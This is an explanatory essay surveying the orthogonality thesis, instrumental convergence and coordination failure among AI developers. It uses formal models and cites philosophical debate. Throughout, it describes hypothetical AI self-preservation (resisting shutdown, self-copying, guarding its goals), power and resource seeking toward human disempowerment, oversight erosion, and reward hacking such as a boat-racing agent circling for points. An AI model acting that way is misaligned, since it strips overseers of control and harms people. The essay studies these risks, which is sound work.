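# Instrumental Convergence, Orthogonality and Multipolar Coordination Failure: The Concepts and the Attempts to Quantify Them

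## What the three ideas claim and what it takes to quantify them

Orthogonality, instrumental convergence and multipolar coordination failure are three ideas about how capable agents behave, alone or with others. Much of the philosophical case that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to catastrophe rests on them. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence were developed in writing about AI between 2008 and 2012, while the study of coordination failure is decades older and comes from economics and political science. All three began as arguments in prose, and since the mid-2010s researchers have tried to restate them as theorems, measurements, games and systems of equations.

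### Goals and paperclips

The arguments concern systems that pursue goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk from March 2008, counts a system as intelligent if it tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. This definition includes both neural networks and theorem provers. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines an artificial agent slightly more narrowly, as a system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. A language model that only answers questions fits this definition poorly, but it fits better when software around it turns a user's request into a plan, carries the plan out and adjusts to the results.

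A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. The standard example comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, whose top goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Making paperclips is its final goal, while getting steel and electricity and staying switched on are instrumental goals.

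In Bostrom's account, an agent could come to have such a goal because well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing its goal system. According to *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, the example originally illustrated a different failure, in which people try to give the system some other goal and its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to them. The difference matters a good deal to anyone trying to prevent the mistake, but less here, because the agent is intelligent and wants paperclips in both cases.

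### The ideas in brief

Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. On this view, an AI whose final goal is to make paperclips could be highly intelligent, and it would not have to give up that goal as it became more intelligent, though some philosophers think that a sufficiently intelligent mind would.

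Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to want the same means. Omohundro made the argument before it had this name, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008). Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and defined them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The talk used the example of a robot that cares only about chess, which will act to stay on because it can't play once it is switched off. In 2012, Bostrom turned this into a general thesis and listed several such means, including survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better technology and more resources.

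The classic text on coordination failure is the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). It argues that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act for their common interest, even when they all agree on what it is and how to reach it, because each does better by leaving the work to the others. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the AI setting for this problem, a multipolar scenario in which no single agent takes over the world. *Superintelligence 17*, part of a reading-group guide to the book, notes that predicting such a world also requires information about how the agents interact. Several developers may each act sensibly and still reach an outcome that all of them like less than another they could have reached.

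### Possibility, tendency, incentive

These ideas so often appear side by side that it is easy to miss how different the evidence for each has to be.

Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible. A survey of the systems developers build could not refute it, because a combination of intelligence and goal that no one builds could still exist. Bostrom says in a footnote that a combination can be logically possible without being easy to produce in practice. The claim also has exceptions at the extremes. A very unintelligent system may be unable to have very complex motives, and a highly intelligent system with an urgent desire to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

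Instrumental convergence is a claim about what is likely across goals, so it allows exceptions. An agent whose final goal is to shut itself down has no use for survival, but this doesn't refute the thesis if such goals are rare. To say that they are rare, we have to specify which goals we are counting and how to weight them. Tarsney proposes imagining a final goal drawn at random, by a rule that favours no outcome over any other, and asking whether an agent with that goal would more likely than not pursue a given thing, such as survival. This captures ignorance about an agent's goals rather well, but whether training gives real systems their goals in anything like this way is a separate and large question.

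Coordination failure is a claim about the outcome that incentives produce, given particular actors, options and rewards. Olson allowed for exceptions when members are coerced or rewarded individually, since either changes what each stands to gain. He also made an exception for small groups, whose members may voluntarily do something for the common purpose, though usually less than would be best for the group. The small-group exception deserves more attention than it tends to get in discussions of AI, because there are few frontier developers.

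### How the ideas combine

None of the three ideas implies catastrophe on its own. Orthogonality allows for a superintelligence devoted to human welfare as well as one devoted to making paperclips. If convergence holds, the paperclip maker has a reason to acquire as much steel as it can, but a weak one will not get much, and one that also cares about people may go no further than buying it. Coordination failures are common and have not ended the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of air pollution, where each person gains by leaving the restraint to others and governments pass laws to force people to pollute less.

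Bostrom's 2012 paper uses the two theses about single agents to answer two reasons for expecting a very intelligent system to be safe. Orthogonality implies that such a system is not guaranteed to be wise and benevolent. Convergence implies that even a system with a harmless goal, such as calculating the decimals of pi, can't be counted on to keep out of everyone's way. The argument also requires the system to be powerful. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university reconstruction of the central argument of the 2014 book, therefore includes a separate premise that a superintelligence would have the means to bring any resources on Earth, including humans, under its control.

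Tarsney starts with the claim that agents with most possible final goals tend to seek power, then identifies two further premises needed to conclude that this poses a catastrophic risk. The first is that developers cannot be very confident, before they deploy an agent, that they have trained the tendency out of it. This premise relies on orthogonality, because high intelligence does not guarantee a goal that would exclude power-seeking, and on the assumption that alignment (making agents want what people want them to want) is hard. The second is that a superhuman agent that values power would endanger humanity. Tarsney defends only part of the starting claim and finds it unclear whether alignment will be hard.

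The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), spelled out what he takes to be the core argument behind much of the concern. Another philosopher, David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lays it out in six premises, all dated to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
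3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity is fully disempowered.
6. That would be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith remarks that the date is not essential. Convergence is supposed to support the premises about alignment and power-seeking, but Thorstad objects that it must be far stronger than its usual statement to do so. The fact that power would help an agent does not show that the agent will seek it. It is even weaker evidence that many agents would seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity, a claim Thorstad calls catastrophic goal pursuit.

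Coordination failure enters this list only through the incentives, as part of the reason a developer might build or release a system it has doubts about. It can also weaken convergence. Bostrom concedes that an agent competing with others of similar power may not find more resources worth the effort of gathering them, and that rivalry complicates the convergent reasons in ways nobody fully understands. A world with many AI systems might see more reckless racing but fewer attempts at conquest, so it would be a mistake to assume that each of the three ideas simply makes the others worse.

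### What a threat taxonomy leaves open

Courses and writing about these dangers often organise them in a threat taxonomy, a set of named ways things could go wrong. *Week 4* of an MIT course on AI alignment, for instance, introduces orthogonality and convergence as groundwork for a survey of risks ranging from bioterrorism to the gradual disempowerment of humans. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks by cause. Misuse is deliberate harm by people, misalignment is an AI system pursuing the wrong goals, and systemic risks arise from the way AI combines with economies and institutions, without any single system behaving badly. The paper lists coordination failure separately, as one of the "risk amplifiers" that make every category more likely and more severe.

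Such a scheme can show a regulator that keeping terrorists away from a model does nothing about a model with bad goals. But it doesn't estimate how probable each threat is, how fast it would arrive, or how strongly one threat amplifies another. Grey and Segerie call their scheme one of many possible, and cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented risks in which many fit no single category. They draw risk as a curve that rises with capability, but say the curve is illustrative, not a forecast. They reserve "catastrophic" for risks that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, but this threshold only separates one category of severity from another.

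### Four ways to put numbers on an idea

One approach is to prove a theorem in an abstract model. For convergence, the usual model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions open to the agent in each, the chance that an action leads to each next state, and rewards. For example, a robot might be idle, pressing paperclips or off. From idle it can move to either of the other states, once pressing it can continue, and once off it stays off. A reward function assigns each state a number that says how much the agent values being there. If pressing gets 1 and the other states get 0, the robot is a paperclip maker. Modellers usually give later rewards less weight. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth, pressing for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10 in total. Being idle is worth 9, because pressing is one step away, and being off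 is worth 0. If the 1 is assigned to off instead, the same robot, with the same planning ability, turns itself off. Modelling agents this way therefore assumes a form of orthogonality rather than proving it.

The remaining claim to prove is about most reward functions. A simple example of such a result has three outcomes with values assigned at random, with no favourites and no ties. An agent that can choose between two of them does better than an agent stuck with the third in two cases out of three, because each outcome is equally likely to be the best. This result is certain only for agents and outcomes of this sort.

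Economists use a utility function to assign a number to the desirability of each outcome. Omohundro argues that a self-improving system would, in the limit, act as if it maximised expected utility, the average of these numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities, because it would want to rid itself of inconsistent preferences that waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive round in circles and waste fuel, and others can exploit the habit for money. Bostrom was less sure, noting that an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by being somewhat incoherent. Tarsney assumes expected utility maximisation in his own model but doubts the standard argument for it.

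Measuring how close real systems come to the ideal requires an operationalisation, a rule that specifies which observations count. For example, researchers could run a paperclip agent a hundred times with an off switch nearby and count the runs in which it disables the switch. A count of 12 would be a fact about an actual system, which no theorem provides. But the count depends on whether the rule includes runs in which the agent only argues against the shutdown, or breaks the switch by accident while clearing the floor. The count alone also doesn't show whether the agent disabled the switch to protect its paperclips or for some other reason.

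Coordination failure is more naturally modelled as a game, which consists of players, their options and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. Suppose two firms are building paperclip agents, and each can test its agent carefully or rush it out. If both test, each gets 3. If both rush, each gets 1. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the careful firm gets 0. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. The only equilibrium here is for both to rush, since each firm gets 1 more by rushing whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer that both tested. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its many-player version appears in the logic of collective action. The payoffs are parameters that the modeller can vary. For example, a fine of more than 1 on each firm that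 rushes would lead both to test. The game therefore gives an exact threshold, but somebody still has to match its units to real firms.

An equilibrium does not describe how events unfold over time, however. That requires a dynamical system, which is a set of variables with equations for how each one changes. The equations are often differential equations, which give a quantity's rate of change at each moment. If an agent's resources R grow at a rate of 10% per year, then dR/dt = 0.1R, and R doubles about every seven years. The replicator equation is a differential equation for a population, in which a strategy's share grows when its payoff is above the average. If many firms meet at random and play the game above without the fine, the share x that rushes follows dx/dt = x(1 − x) and climbs from 1% to 99% in about nine units of time.

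A system is coupled when the change in one variable depends on another. Let S be the strength of human oversight, which holds the agent's growth back, and let the agent wear oversight down at a rate that depends on its resources:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = (0.1 - 0.2S)\,R \qquad\qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = -cR$$

If R starts at 1 and S at 0.7, there is enough oversight to make R shrink at first. When the constant c is 0.003, R keeps shrinking towards zero and oversight settles at 0.6. When c is 0.005, R falls to a fifth of its starting size, but oversight breaks down and R then grows without limit. A threat taxonomy would have the same two entries for both cases, an agent that gathers resources and an erosion of human control. The cases differ in the value of c, which can't be found by algebra.

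## The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis takes its name from geometry. Bostrom pictures possible agents as points on a graph, with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and holds that an agent could in principle be almost anywhere on it. The picture is loose because goals have no natural order. Many people also misread "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated", which is a much stronger claim than the one Bostrom defends.

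### Reason and desire

Bostrom wrote partly to counter the habit of attributing human motives to machines. Human minds form a small cluster among the minds that could exist. An evolved alien might well care about food, injury or its offspring, but an AI need not care about any of them. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom adds that such an AI would be easier to create than one with human-like values.

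The thesis has a forerunner in David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an agent could learn everything, including what is good, and still want only to count sand. Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could hold even if beliefs alone can motivate. The agent might have other desires strong enough to override its motivating beliefs. It might become highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Or engineers might build a powerful system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire.

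The thesis depends heavily on a narrow meaning of "intelligence", roughly skill at planning. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except on Tuesdays, and so prefers agony next Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom can agree, because the man may still plan superbly, and the thesis is only about that sort of skill. This can seem to make the thesis true merely by definition. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, replies that if an agent can build structures that capture the energy of a star, it makes no practical difference whether we call it intelligent. That is a good answer to the objection about definitions, but it leaves open whether anything could acquire such skills without also acquiring better goals.

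### Four claims under one name

At least four claims go by the name of orthogonality. The weakest is that a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer is logically possible. Bostrom's wording commits him to little more than this. A stronger claim is that such an agent could exist in our universe, with finite matter and computing time. In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong defends this claim and tries to extend it to agents that people could build.

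Stronger again is the claim that a brilliant paperclip maker would be no harder to build than an equally brilliant agent with some other goal. Yudkowsky's "strong form" of the thesis comes close to this. It holds that an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. Jessica Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, restates it in terms of the length of computer code. If K is the length of the shortest program that does a job, the strong form implies roughly

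$$K(\text{agent}) \approx K(\text{intelligence}) + K(\text{goal}) + \text{constant}$$

so that a designer could write the two parts separately and join them at a fixed cost. Complicated goals would still cost more than simple ones, but no goal would cost extra because the agent was clever.

The fourth claim is statistical. Among the systems that developers actually build, learning how intelligent a system is would tell us nothing about its goals:

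$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{intelligence}) = P(\text{goal})$$

The first claim does not imply the fourth, though it is easy to move from one to the other. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) does so in two sentences, arguing that because any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, we should expect no correlation between a machine's intelligence and its alignment with our values. But a manufacturer can put any engine in a car of any colour, and if people who like fast cars also like red ones, colour and power will still be correlated on the road. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a small poll in which 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. With the question worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility, so the confusion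 may be partly about what "no relationship" means.

The argument for risk needs more than the first claim, because something can be logically possible but too unlikely to worry about. But it needs much less than statistical independence between intelligence and goals. Tarsney's version requires only some doubt about how a deployed agent will behave. Suppose intelligence improved goals so much that only one in fifty highly capable systems had a harmful one. Intelligence and goals would not be independent, yet if developers built fifty such systems and each was a separate draw, the chance of at least one having a harmful goal would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

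The argument does need developers' methods to have a fair chance of producing a capable system with a harmful goal, and it also needs the system's intelligence not to correct that goal afterwards. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini likewise conclude that whether intelligence is compatible with most goals matters less than whether it is compatible with the goals future systems will actually have. There are reasons to expect some correlation between intelligence and goals. The forum essay points out that the vast majority of developers want their systems to be compatible with human life, and that it may prove impossible to model social behaviour well without some genuine sense of responsibility. Thought experiments about paperclips can't settle these empirical questions.

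### The goal as a free input

The cleanest argument for the thesis is formal. In standard decision theory, an agent with beliefs P and utility function U picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(s)$$

Here s ranges over the possible outcomes. The agent's skill depends on how accurate P is and how thoroughly the agent searches over actions. U can be any function from outcomes to numbers, and replacing paperclips with sand leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, has the same structure. The designer supplies a reward function, and the learning algorithm runs the same way for any such function. The limiting case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that is about as good as any agent could be at maximising whatever reward signal it receives.

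For agents of this kind the thesis is trivially true, as Armstrong admits. But no computer can run AIXI, and neither neural networks nor humans have a separate component for a utility function. Limited computing power also makes it harder to separate goals from ability. Suppose we want a chess program that plays to lose against an opponent who is also trying to lose. If the program could search every line of play to the end, we would only need to reverse the sign of its final score. Real programs stop searching early and rely on rules of thumb, such as the value of a queen, and these don't simply reverse. A player needs strong pieces to force an unwilling opponent to deliver checkmate, so a program that threw its queen away would play badly. A program that plays to lose is possible, but somebody has to develop new rules of thumb for it. *Orthogonality Is Expensive*, another forum post, argues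 more generally that completely separating goals from ability is one end of a trade-off, and that systems can save computation by specialising in patterns that recur.

To get from AIXI to the physical world, Armstrong imagines an AIXI-like agent that has some goal G and must design the most effective G-pursuing agent that could run in our universe. The agent it designs can exist, even though the designer can't. That agent might still be poor at pursuing G. For that to be true, Armstrong argues, a human society that badly wanted an efficient agent with goal G would have to fail to design one, even with huge resources and a million years, and a society that wanted G itself would have to fail to achieve it. Yudkowsky argues more briefly that if aliens credibly offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of them, and that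 an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same problem.

Armstrong supports the thesis for agents that people could build by describing ways to build them. He says these constructions make the thesis more likely but do not prove it. Human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and an AI that copied a human mind could have any of them. One construction for superintelligence uses an oracle, a system that only answers questions about the world. If engineers attached it to a human-level AI with goal G, the AI could ask what each of its options would lead to and choose the best one for G. Together, the two systems would pursue G with superhuman skill. Anyone who thinks that all superintelligences would end up with one of a few goals must also explain why this would happen even if their designers tried to prevent it. Armstrong finds such convergence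 very unlikely, but is less sure that every kind of goal is possible.

Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that current practice already resembles the formal picture, since developers can train systems to excel at more or less any reward function, including badly chosen ones. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was supposed to win a boat race but was rewarded for points, and learned to steer in circles collecting them. Dung leaves open whether developers could choose rewards this freely and still train a system to be broadly competent in the real world. Even a free choice of reward would not be a free choice of goal, because the system's goal results from training and may differ from the reward function. Bales and colleagues also describe an agent that learned to collect shields in a world with monsters and kept collecting them in worlds without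 monsters.

### Goals that do not fit

Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. One exception is Bostrom's example of an agent with an urgent desire to be unintelligent, though Armstrong adds that it is hard to see how such an agent could have become intelligent in the first place. The exception is narrow, because an agent that wanted to be unintelligent a century from now might stay intelligent until then to make sure nothing got in the way. Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and defends a claim only about which agents can exist, not about how they change over time.

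Even a very capable agent would be helpless if its goal were too complex, for example if describing the goal took five planets' worth of material or consulting it took twenty years each time. Such limits barely weaken the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, but they rule out strict independence between the two. Suppose a simple mind can represent only the ten simplest goals, a more intelligent one can represent a thousand, including those ten, and each mind is equally likely to have any goal it can represent. The simple mind is then certain to have one of the ten simplest goals, while the more intelligent one has a 1% chance of having one of them.

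An agent that discovers moral truths is a much harder case, and most of the philosophical objections turn on it.

### Does the risk argument equivocate?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis on one reading but deny that it supports the conclusion that AI poses an existential risk. They reconstruct the argument for that conclusion from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They find the first plausible only for general intelligence, meaning the kind humans have but more of it, and the second only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end without ever questioning the end. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

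Müller and Cannon's case rests on the ability to step outside a task. An adult playing chess with a child may decide that an enjoyable game matters more than winning. A program that can't consider anything outside chess is not a threat. To become dangerous, it would have to widen its view enough to recognize that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon question why its view would widen only that far. They imagine a vastly improved Go program which, according to the standard argument, can work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but can't work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. They think it is arbitrary to allow the first inference and rule out the second.

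The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider every thought on their list but would not necessarily accept them. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is green cheese. If the program's only standard of "better" is the number of games it wins, then the claim that sparing humans is better, other things being equal, is also false by that standard. Likewise, a paperclip maker would judge the goal of preserving ecosystems by how many paperclips it would yield, and would therefore usually keep its current goal. Häggström allows for exceptions. If a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip maker adopted ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promised 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did, the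 paperclip maker would make the change.

Broad skill at achieving goals is enough to make an agent dangerous, and it includes the ability to follow an ethical argument without being moved by it. This answers the charge of equivocation, but it assumes an agent with a fixed final goal by which it judges everything else. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip maker couldn't simply see that ecosystems matter more, Häggström answered that an agent that switched goals for that reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. On that reasoning, no change of mind could count against the thesis, and Häggström later conceded that his answer was somewhat circular.

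People reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, which supports Müller and Cannon. But Bales and colleagues point out that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such reflection. I think these examples count for more than the cases where people revised their goals, because the argument for risk requires only that some capable agents keep harmful goals.

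### Would moral knowledge move it?

A moral realist holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True*, a forum essay, defends the realist's hope that an agent far smarter than any human would work out that some things aren't worth doing. Bostrom had argued that a strong enough standing desire could override any such insight. The essay responds that developers can't write desires directly into an AI. They train it and accept whatever desires develop, which leaves open whether it would have one that strong.

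Häggström says the realist needs objective moral truths to exist, a sufficiently intelligent agent to be able to learn them, and that knowledge to compel the agent to act on them. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and concedes that, if it holds, much of the reply to Müller and Cannon fails. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, which ties moral judgement to motivation. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both, but Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably smaller.

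Even people who hold both views may not get the conclusion they want. Dung argues that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A professor could write excellent papers on ethics and have no inclination to act on them. A strict internalist can accept that such a person could exist, but would deny that the professor sincerely judges anything to be wrong. Similarly, a superintelligence could explain flawlessly why killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, and the internalist would say only that it had never made a real moral judgement. Even a superintelligence that did act on objective morality might harm us. Häggström recalls Bostrom's suggestion that if pleasure is all that matters, a moral superintelligence would have strong reasons to convert all the matter it could, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

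The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung also discusses, has a more empirical version of the objection. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, and points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, systems might acquire moral sensitivity by default as they became more capable, and removing it might damage their other abilities. Dung replies that moral understanding is distinct from moral motivation. This defends the claim that a bad superintelligence is possible but does much less to show that one is likely, and Railton's suggestion is about likelihood.

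### Neither independent nor tied together

Taylor rejects both the strong form of orthogonality and its opposite, the "diagonality thesis", which holds that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor's obliqueness thesis is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading every agent to the same ones. Taylor mainly disputes the idea that we can divide a mind into beliefs, which improve with thought, and values, which do not change.

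One argument against the thesis concerns the concepts an agent uses to define its goals. Humans evolved their drives long before anyone knew physics, and there is no agreed way to define a desire for social acceptance in terms of particles. Taylor suggests that paperclips, too, are a natural thing to care about at roughly human intelligence but an increasingly odd one above it. A superintelligence could presumably still recognise a paperclip, so this does little to show that a superintelligent paperclip maker is impossible. It is a better argument against the claim that all combinations of intelligence and goals are equally easy to build.

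Another argument draws on logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which programs bet on them. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and their probabilities can settle at many different values, so different versions of the algorithm can disagree about them. These probabilities still shift over time to become consistent with those of other statements. Taylor takes this as a model of how values might behave in a mind with limited computing power.

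Taylor also argues that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate an agent's beliefs from its values. Suppose an agent thinks sun and rain are equally likely. Sunglasses are worth 4 to it in the sun, an umbrella is worth 3 in the rain, and either is worth nothing in the wrong weather. The expected values are 2 and 1.5, so it packs the sunglasses. A second agent thinks rain is twice as likely as sun but cares half as much about what happens in the rain. Its expected values are 4/3 and 1, in the same ratio, so it makes the same choice. If intelligence changes beliefs, and different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same choices, it would be surprising if values were independent of intelligence. Taylor considers this one of the weaker arguments, and it has little force when a designer has written the utility function and knows which part of the agent it is.

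*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, accepts Taylor's point and adds that the paperclip example relies on an unstated assumption that a "dumb target" would remain stable however long the agent reflected. Yudkowsky defends that assumption by arguing that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he could foresee the killings. This defence works for an agent that knows its own goal and can predict the effect of changing it. It is less convincing for a system whose goals drift as a side effect of learning, because the system never gets to choose whether to accept the change.

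*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that language models absorb values along with knowledge from human writing, and that these values help them focus on what is relevant. Without such guidance, a system would face the frame problem, the difficulty of picking out the few considerations that matter to a decision from more than any computer could search. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. If this is right, it counts against the independence of intelligence and goals in the systems people actually build. Researchers have begun to study this question by measurement. But human writing also records a great deal of cruelty, and a model could learn from it what is relevant to a poisoner. Heylighen still thinks the real challenge of alignment is getting language models to apply the ethical values they have learned, which suggests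 that absorbing those values is not enough.

Nobody knows how oblique the relationship between intelligence and values is. Taylor's rough guess is "3 degrees off", or almost diagonal, but Taylor adds that it is unclear what question this answers. Calculating an angle between the two would require a way to measure both, although some modellers do treat values as literal angles. Wei Dai commented on the essay that alignment seems as important as ever, as long as mature superintelligences don't all end up with the same values and only some of those values are ones we could recognise as our own.

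## The instrumental convergence thesis

Bostrom thinks we can predict part of what a superintelligence would do even if its intelligence does not determine its goals, because agents with very different final goals need many of the same things to achieve them. Prediction should even get easier as agents become more intelligent, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it.

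### Drives and convergent goals

In 2008 Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives. One is to improve themselves, because a better algorithm makes a system better at its task for the rest of its existence. Omohundro doubted that designers could suppress this drive for long, because a system given a revulsion against changing its own code could build another agent to run the improved version. Another drive is to be rational, since inconsistent preferences waste resources.

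A system will also try to keep its utility function as it is. An agent that loves books, for example, would avoid acquiring the goal of burning them, because it would then work against what it now wants. Omohundro allows three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, so that the agent scores best by changing it. The function might take up so much storage that the agent benefits from deleting the parts it never uses. Or an agent might give itself a desire for revenge and let its rivals see it, to deter them, even though acting on that desire would harm the agent.

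The drive to avoid counterfeit utility depends on how designers define the goal. A chess robot whose goal is to maximize its stored count of wins can edit the count instead of playing, but editing the count doesn't help a robot whose goal is to win actual games.

The last two drives, self-protection and resource acquisition, are the most worrying. A system will protect itself because a robot that is switched off can't win games. One way to do this is to make copies of itself and spread them out. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, adds that a system with many copies would usually still want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of theirs. A system will also acquire space, time, matter and energy, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of them.

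Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Filing a tax return helps people with all sorts of goals to stay out of trouble, but nobody has a drive to do it. Bostrom's own list has five entries, each with a reason and most with a qualification:

- **Survival.** An agent that still exists later can do more for its goal. A particular copy may matter little to software that can duplicate itself.
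- **Keeping its final goals.** A future self with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. Bostrom thinks this may be more basic than survival for software agents.
- **Greater intelligence and knowledge.** Both improve decisions, but they have costs. The larva of the sea squirt swims about until it finds a rock to settle on, then digests part of its own brain.
- **Better technology.** It gets more of what the agent wants out of the same inputs, provided the gain exceeds the cost of developing and learning to use it.
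- **Resources.** An agent with advanced technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose. Probes that copy themselves would let it collect resources across much of the universe for the price of building and launching one.

Bostrom argues that even a modest goal can lead an agent to acquire resources without limit. An agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips could make them, then use more resources to check its count again and again. Suppose the chance of an undetected mistake starts at one in a thousand and each check halves it. After ten checks, another would improve the agent's chance of success by about one in two million. The agent would still run that check if using resources had no downside for it and it wanted nothing else. If it gave even a little weight to leaving other people's property alone, it would have stopped much earlier.

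### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad divides Bostrom's one-sentence statement of the thesis into two claims. The first, which Thorstad calls goal realization, is that certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. The second, which he calls goal pursuit, is that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those things. Thorstad argues that the second claim doesn't follow from the first, because agents have more than one goal.

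Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. An argument about human extinction or disempowerment also needs more than goal pursuit. Most people pursue money to some degree, but few would rob a bank, and fewer still want permanent control over humanity, which most would find unappealing even if they could have it. The argument needs catastrophic goal pursuit, in which many agents would pursue such goals to the point of exterminating or permanently disempowering humanity.

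Carlsmith had already considered the objection that most people do not want power very much. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he replies that few people try to start a billion-dollar company because the effort is rarely worth it, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This is true, and it is compatible with Thorstad's bank example, which concerns power that requires wronging someone rather than power that takes little effort to get. An agent could take all the power it can get without harming anyone and seek no more.

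Simple systems sometimes pursue something just because it is useful for their goals. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both learned to take control of the movable blocks and ramps. But these agents had no competing values, and nobody was trying to train the behaviour out of them.

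For this reason Carlsmith limits his version of the thesis to misaligned agents. If a capable agent makes plans to pursue a goal its designers did not intend, we should expect it, by default, to seek power in unintended ways in at least some circumstances. He calls this an empirical claim, which could turn out false. A system running an electrical grid might plan to send all the electricity to one of two towns without ever considering plans to gain power for itself. Training might produce such habits, though Carlsmith suspects this would be delicate, because the system would have to keep overlooking plans it understands well enough to recognize as useful.

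Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it will not take over the world to make them drink more. It would do so only if it gave far too little weight to human disempowerment, or valued something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm. Thorstad tests a well-known example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad proposed this to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already well behind the best, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

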